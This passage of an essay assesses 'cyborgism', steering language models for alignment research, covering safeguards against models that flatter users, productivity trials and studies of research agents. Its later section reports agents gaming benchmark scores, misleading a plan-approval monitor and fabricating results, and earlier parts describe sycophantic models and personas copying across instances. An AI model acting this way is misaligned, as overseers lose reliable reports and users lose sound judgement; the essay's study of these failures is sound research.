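The first safeguard is for the operator to write down and save her view before a session, along with what would change her mind. Afterwards she looks for the cause of each change in her view. A source she has opened or a calculation she has repeated is a good cause. If she has only become more confident, the model has probably just agreed with her.

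She also sets a time limit in advance, with an alarm she has to stand up to switch off, and doesn't start late in the evening. An hour is reasonable, though the figure is arbitrary. Flipnash's warning and the account of the three-month episode both mention lost sleep, and the worst conversations in the Claude study were long. That doesn't prove a limit would have helped, because people who are already absorbed also talk for longer.

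When the alarm goes off, she closes the conversation and begins the next one in a fresh context. This precaution has the best indirect support, since Lu and colleagues measured how chat models drift over the course of a conversation. If the product saves notes about its users, she has to switch that feature off, or the new window may not be a fresh context. Another reason to write the opening summary herself is that a summary the old conversation's model writes could carry a persona into the new one. One commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* observed that about a paragraph of a persona's text is enough for another instance to continue as the same persona. The person who went through the three-month episode said they had brought one back this way in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi.

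Next she explains the idea to a colleague who has not seen the conversation. Mills advises writing it without a model's help, at first in a few sentences, and seeing whether it gets through to people. The colleague shouldn't read the transcript beforehand, because fifty pages of agreement may persuade them too. Ideally, the colleague has no stake in the idea and is used to telling her she is wrong. The explanation is useful even if it only shows her that she can't state the idea without the vocabulary she and the model invented.

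Then she makes a prediction that can fail. Suppose her new theory implies that a certain prompt will change a model's behaviour in half of all new conversations, while her old view implies one in ten. She is 90 percent sure of the theory, runs 20 conversations and sees the change in 2. This result is about 1,570 times more probable under the old view, so even after weeks of encouragement, an afternoon's test should lower her confidence from 90 percent to about 0.6 percent. One LessWrong user had a simpler plan for testing grander claims. If a chatbot ever announced that the two of them had a new superpower, the user would try to use it to turn the price of a coffee into much more on prediction markets.

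Some signs mean that she should stop altogether for a while, and not just start a new conversation:

- The model has given itself a name, or tells her that she is among the first to understand it.
- Every objection turns into further confirmation of the theory.
- She asks the model whether she is going mad, or needs its permission for ordinary decisions.
- A generated character's words hurt her hours later.
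- She sleeps or eats much less than usual and feels unusually energetic.
- She hides the sessions from people she would normally tell.

The first sign comes from Mills and several others come from the accounts above, but the list is not a diagnostic test. The most urgent sign is sleeping and eating less while feeling full of energy, because it can be the beginning of mania. Someone in this state often feels better than ever, so she should ask a friend beforehand to watch for it, and agree to see a doctor if the friend tells her to, without consulting the model first.

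## Judging whether the methods speed up alignment research

The safeguards against losing one's judgement take time and are worthwhile only if cyborgism helps alignment research. No controlled trial appears to have tested whether it does. The available evidence consists of proponents' testimony, an argument about the largest gain the method could bring, and experiments on related work, mostly programming and machine-learning research.

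### What Janus claimed to have gained

In the appendix to *Cyborgism*, Janus admits that GPT-3 had given little direct help with alignment research. The admission is credible because Janus is one of the method's most enthusiastic users. Janus did find GPT-3 good at inventing intricate proposals in the style of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and at naming the abstractions in them. Janus and collaborators had a running joke that whenever one of them suggested an idea, GPT-3 had already generated it days, weeks or months earlier. If that is roughly true, the model was producing usable ideas and Janus was leaving some of them unused, so a shortage of ideas was probably not what held the research back.

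Janus claimed only indirect gains, saying that long sessions had taught them how language models work, made odd behaviour easier to notice, and built a skill that would be useful with stronger models. Some of these claims include dates, so readers can compare them with what happened later.

The best example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Today's reasoning models depend on the same idea. Janus reports writing about the technique and why it works in 2020, two years before most of the field recognised it. That date is about right, because the Google paper that made the technique famous appeared in January 2022. But Janus adds that other heavy users of GPT-3 also knew about it early, so the example supports spending hours a day with a model and is only weak evidence for Loom or branching.

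Janus reported mode collapse in November 2022, and others measured the same narrowing of outputs the next year, but Janus had blamed the wrong training method. Simulator theory, from September 2022, also held up in part. Anthropic's researchers built on it in 2026, though their coin-flip experiment counts against treating a chat model as a pure predictor. Janus's claim to have noticed "emergent situational awareness" is harder to check. In Janus's stories, characters worked out that they were living in a simulation. Researchers now measure a related but different ability, which is whether models recognise that they are taking a test.

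This is a respectable record, but nobody kept a list of the observations that came to nothing, and the four good ones are weaker evidence if there were also forty bad ones. People who aren't skilled operators notice odd behaviour too. Anthropic cited posts from Janus's account when it described the spiritual bliss state, but ordinary users of X found Claude Opus 5's strange replies.

The third gain was a forecast that skill at steering GPT-3 would carry over to the next generation of models, which Janus expected to be much more directly useful. Models did become more useful, but mainly as chat models and agents, whose outputs vary too little for the old method of choosing among continuations to help much. It is an open question whether someone with years of practice on GPT-3 gets more out of a 2026 model than a newcomer does.

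### How much faster research could go

The commenter who cited Amdahl's law against *Cyborgism* compared research to baking: a hundred people can prepare a cake very quickly, but it still has to bake for half an hour. The general form of the law also covers tools that aren't instant. If a tool makes a share p of the work k times faster, the whole speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Suppose a researcher's tools make 60 percent of her work ten times faster. That part now takes 6 percent of the original total time and the rest still takes 40 percent, so she works about 2.2 times faster overall. Even if the tools were infinitely fast, the remaining 40 percent would limit her to 2.5 times her original speed.

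| Share of the work the tool speeds up | That share goes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

The formula leaves out the time spent reading and checking what the model produces. If checking adds 20 percent of the original working time, or one day in a five-day week, the researcher's work takes 66 percent of the original time and her speed-up falls from 2.2 to 1.5. Even fairly generous assumptions, once checking is included, lead to about the same figure as the critic's seemingly dismissive guess of a gain below 50 percent.

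Branching also mostly helps researchers come up with ideas, framings and objections. If this takes up 15 percent of a researcher's week, doing it instantly would make her at most 18 percent faster overall. Reading papers, working through a proof and deciding which problem to tackle would take as long as before.

Another commenter agreed that autonomous AI would eventually outcompete people who steer models, but replied that nobody had settled how far human-steered work could go before then, and that people should build the tools to find out. The critic still thought that the many rare and awkward cases that resist automation would keep the gain small, and that agents would do better.

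A better reply is that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks. It is a sound guide to how fast a researcher can get through those tasks, but a poor guide to how soon she will understand something. *Cyborgism* concedes that speeding up existing work will only achieve so much, and hopes instead to enable kinds of thinking that people couldn't do before. Even without new kinds of thinking, an idea can save far more time than it took to generate. If a model produces a fatal objection in the first week of a project instead of the third month, the researcher saves most of three months, though the tool has only shortened a task of an hour or two. People also do more of a task when it becomes faster, and extra ideas can partly replace slower work. But a persuasive wrong idea can waste three months of her time.

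### Trials with experienced programmers

The best-known measurement of people working with AI comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

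Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts also predicted a saving, which economists put at 39 percent and machine-learning experts at 38 percent. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warn that the result may not apply to other settings or to later models.

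It may already be out of date. On 24 February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a follow-up with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The figures are changes in the time per task when AI was allowed:

| Group | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, follow-up | −18% | −38% to +9% |
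| New programmers, follow-up | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR doesn't trust the estimates. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Participants who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

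This kind of selection could hide a large effect. Suppose programmers submit 60 percent of their tasks and hold back the rest, and that AI cuts the time by 4 percent on the submitted tasks but would cut it by 50 percent on the others. If the tasks are equally long, the true saving is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 50, or about 22 percent, but the trial shows 4 percent. METR thinks AI probably does speed programmers up by now and that its own estimate is probably too low, but it considers the data very weak evidence for the size of the effect.

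Asking people directly gives much higher numbers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, about two hundred of whom were researchers, academics or PhD students. It asked separately how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful work they produced with it (value). The median answer was 3 times for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question's wording.

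The gap makes sense because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. Cyborgism is an extreme case. An operator can generate twenty comment threads about her draft in an afternoon. Writing them by hand would take a month, so the measured speedup is very large, but nobody would have done that, and she may keep only one objection from them.

Even the answers about value are doubtful. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two of the measures. METR was able to look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

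### What carries over to conceptual work

The programmers' mistake about their own speed is the finding that applies best to alignment research. They had worked on these projects for years, and reviewers usually checked their code before it was merged, yet they misjudged both the direction and the size of the effect. Someone developing an alignment argument gets far less correction, so her feeling that a session with a model saved her a week is even weaker evidence than the programmers' estimates. The same applies to the reports from Janus and other proponents, and to Demski's unfavorable report on the models in 2024.

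The 19 percent slowdown applies least to alignment research, because it was measured with early 2025 tools on clearly specified tasks. The participants did resemble alignment researchers in being experts doing familiar work, and their slowdown fits Demski's remark that models help beginners more than experts. But none of the programmers in these trials used a base model or branched a text, so the trials don't measure what a trained operator gains.

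A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of many older experiments on whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that called for a decision, and the combinations did better when the task was to create something. The AI systems in those experiments are now obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest. But comparing the combination with the better of the two alone is still the right test, because a person with a model could beat a person without one and still do worse than an agent working alone.

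### Agents with a score to improve

Agents have now succeeded at one kind of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults of language models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Each fault had three to five public benchmarks, and five agents worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, write up a training method, train a small open model with it for about half an hour on a single processor, receive a score and share the result with the other four.

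A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which drops sharply if a method does poorly on any one test. If a method closes 40, 40 and 5 percent of three gaps, the ordinary average is 28 percent, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 20 percent. If it makes no progress on one test, the geometric mean is zero. Methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

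For each of the ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, for good reason. The people never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If all 150 were equally good and differed only by chance, the best would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 1 for the best of four human ideas. The human ideas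 were also easy to beat on three of the seven faults, where none both scored above zero and left the model's abilities intact.

Another part of the study is more relevant to cyborgism. The researchers gave each of 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so human direction added no measurable benefit, at least when it consisted of one idea at the start. The study didn't test an operator who intervenes throughout and reacts to what she sees, as in cyborgism.

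The agents did show the narrowness that makes chat models hard to branch. Of their methods for sycophancy, 98 percent were variations on one approach. When the researchers accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel enough, novelty rose and scores stayed about as high or improved. In a separate audit, the novel method did much better on one fault and worse on another. Janus did this kind of selection by hand, but if a model can do it too, an operator has to show that she selects better than the model.

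### Agents with an open question

Most conceptual work has no benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the structure and control of language models' personas, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles a model's training data. The agents, again running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, and additional computing for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

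The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had handled all the engineering, including literature searches and hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers thought their first hypotheses were reasonable and much like the reviewers' own early ideas. But in the persona project, the agent planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration and stopped after five, having tried one method and got some basic positive results. Both agents tested ideas on small or artificial data, gave them up too soon, and ended with negative results that the evidence was too weak to support. One reviewer, David Africa, noted that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

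AI reviewers gave the agents many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the agents treated serious and minor objections much alike, and responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same faults recurred, though this time the agent used up its budget in just over two days.

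Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the project's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Still, a mild prejudice would not explain scores as low as 1 and 2.

The contrast with the study by Chen and colleagues fits Demski's 2025 view that models do well where good feedback is available. An agent that gets a score after every half-hour run doesn't need to judge whether an idea is promising. Open questions do require that kind of judgment, and the operator is supposed to contribute it by deciding which objection matters or when to start again.

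This result is encouraging for people who want to stay involved, but it supports cyborgism less than it may seem to. An expert who read the agent's log once a day could have sent it back to exploring after the first five hours. That kind of supervision would take perhaps half an hour a day, whereas in cyborgism a person chooses every paragraph of a joint train of thought. Until somebody compares the two, supervision is the more natural one to try first because it takes less of the expert's time.

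### What is left of the 2023 forecast

*Cyborgism* argued against agents partly on the grounds that they would be of little use for research until shortly before they became dangerous. That no longer holds as a general claim. Besides the work on small models, Chen and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training. The audit covers only those ten faults, but closing most of the gap to the released version with about 2,400 examples is more than marginal help. The forecast still looks right for open questions, where alignment research most needs ideas.

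The agents' misconduct weakens the case that they speed up research. Of the 1,601 methods in the main experiments, 39 (2.4 percent) involved cheating. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that had to approve its plan. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, but one agent left an access token, a kind of password, in its published code. Subordinate agents also made up or misdescribed results five times, which the main agent caught.

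These results show that agents capable of useful research already try to get around the rules some of the time, though they don't show an agent that could take control away from humanity, the danger described in the post. The 2.4 percent counts only what the monitor detected, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to hide. An experiment with a monitor and sealed-off test data is about the safest place to run an agent, so a low rate there gives little reassurance about agents with access to real systems.

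The post's related concern, that better assistants would also speed up AI capabilities work, has held up better. The arrangement that improves a sycophancy score could improve almost any other score in the same way. Chen and colleagues expect that capabilities may advance faster than alignment because feedback on capabilities is easier to get, while the harder alignment failures may appear only over days of work.

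### A trial that could settle it

A suitable trial would give the same conceptual questions to researchers working in different ways, and to agents. There would be four arms:

- A researcher works alone, with papers and a search engine but no language model.
- A researcher uses an ordinary chat model.
- A trained operator uses Loom with a base model, and may also use the chat model from the second arm.
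- An agent receives the question and returns its answer without help.

Letting the operator use the same chat model matters because the best base models are hard to get. If she had only an older base model, the trial would mostly compare an old model with a new one.

The organisers could take 24 questions from unpublished work, as Kirgis and colleagues did, so that neither the participants nor the models can look up the answers. Each question should be small enough to answer in a four-page memo after two days' work. For example, a question could ask whether a proposal for having one model check another depends on an unstated assumption. The organisers would assign the questions, because the programmers in METR's follow-up held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. Short, well-paid sessions, which METR is considering for its own work, would make participants less likely to drop out.

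All participants would first take the same 40-hour course in using chat models and in branching. Each would then answer three different questions, one in each of the human arms, in random order. Because each person is compared with themselves, no arm can do better just by having abler operators. The course is the weak point because it is short compared with the roughly six months that Janus spent practising intensively. A few experienced operators should therefore also take part, with their results reported separately. If they benefit and the newcomers don't, the method may work but take too long for most people to learn.

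Before grading, an editor would give all the memos the same format and length, because generated prose is often easy to recognise. Three experts would grade each memo without being told which arm produced it, and would then guess the arm. If they guess much better than chance, the grading wasn't really blind. One grader isn't enough. According to Kirgis and colleagues, when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, about half of the variation in scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If half of the variation in one expert's grades is noise, averaging three independent grades raises the reliable share of the variation to 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75 percent.

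The number of participants depends mainly on how small a difference the organisers want to detect:

n = 2 (1 − ρ) (z₁ + z₂)² / (d² R)

Here d is the true difference between two arms in standard deviations, R is the reliable share of the variation in grades, and ρ is the correlation between the grades that the same person gets in different arms. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and set the risks of a false alarm and of missing a real effect, respectively. Suppose the organisers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which makes z₂ 0.84. Comparing the operator with each of the other three arms requires a stricter threshold than usual, so z₁ is 2.39. With R at 0.75 and a guess of 0.4 for ρ, n is 67 people. They would write 201 memos, and the agents would write another 67.

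That is more than twice as many people as Chen and colleagues recruited, but it is not impossible. At the $150 an hour they paid, and with two hours per grading, the course, sessions and grading would cost about $1.1 million. Detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation would take four times as many people, perhaps more than the field could spare. The smaller trial could therefore detect or rule out a large benefit, but would probably miss a modest one. Participants should also estimate how much each method helped them before they see their grades, which would show whether operators misjudge their own gains as the programmers did.

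If the operators beat both the agents and the people with a chat model, the result would be the first solid evidence for cyborgism as a research method. If they only match the people with a chat model, branching isn't worth its drawbacks for this kind of question. If the agents win, the critic who cited Amdahl's law was right about where the gains would come from.

Two-day questions can't test the indirect gains that Janus valued most, but a forecasting contest could do so cheaply. The organisers would write 50 questions about a newly released model, such as whether it will answer a message of three hyphens with a document in more than half of attempts. Long-time operators and other machine-learning researchers would each give a probability, and only then would anyone run the tests. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

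B = (1/n) Σ (p_i − o_i)²

Here n is the number of questions, p_i is the forecast probability, and o_i is 1 if the behaviour occurred and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. If the operators averaged 0.15 and the others 0.22 over several such contests, the operators' long practice would probably have taught them something about models that other researchers don't know. If the scores were equal, Janus's early observations would look more like a few good discoveries by a very persistent user.
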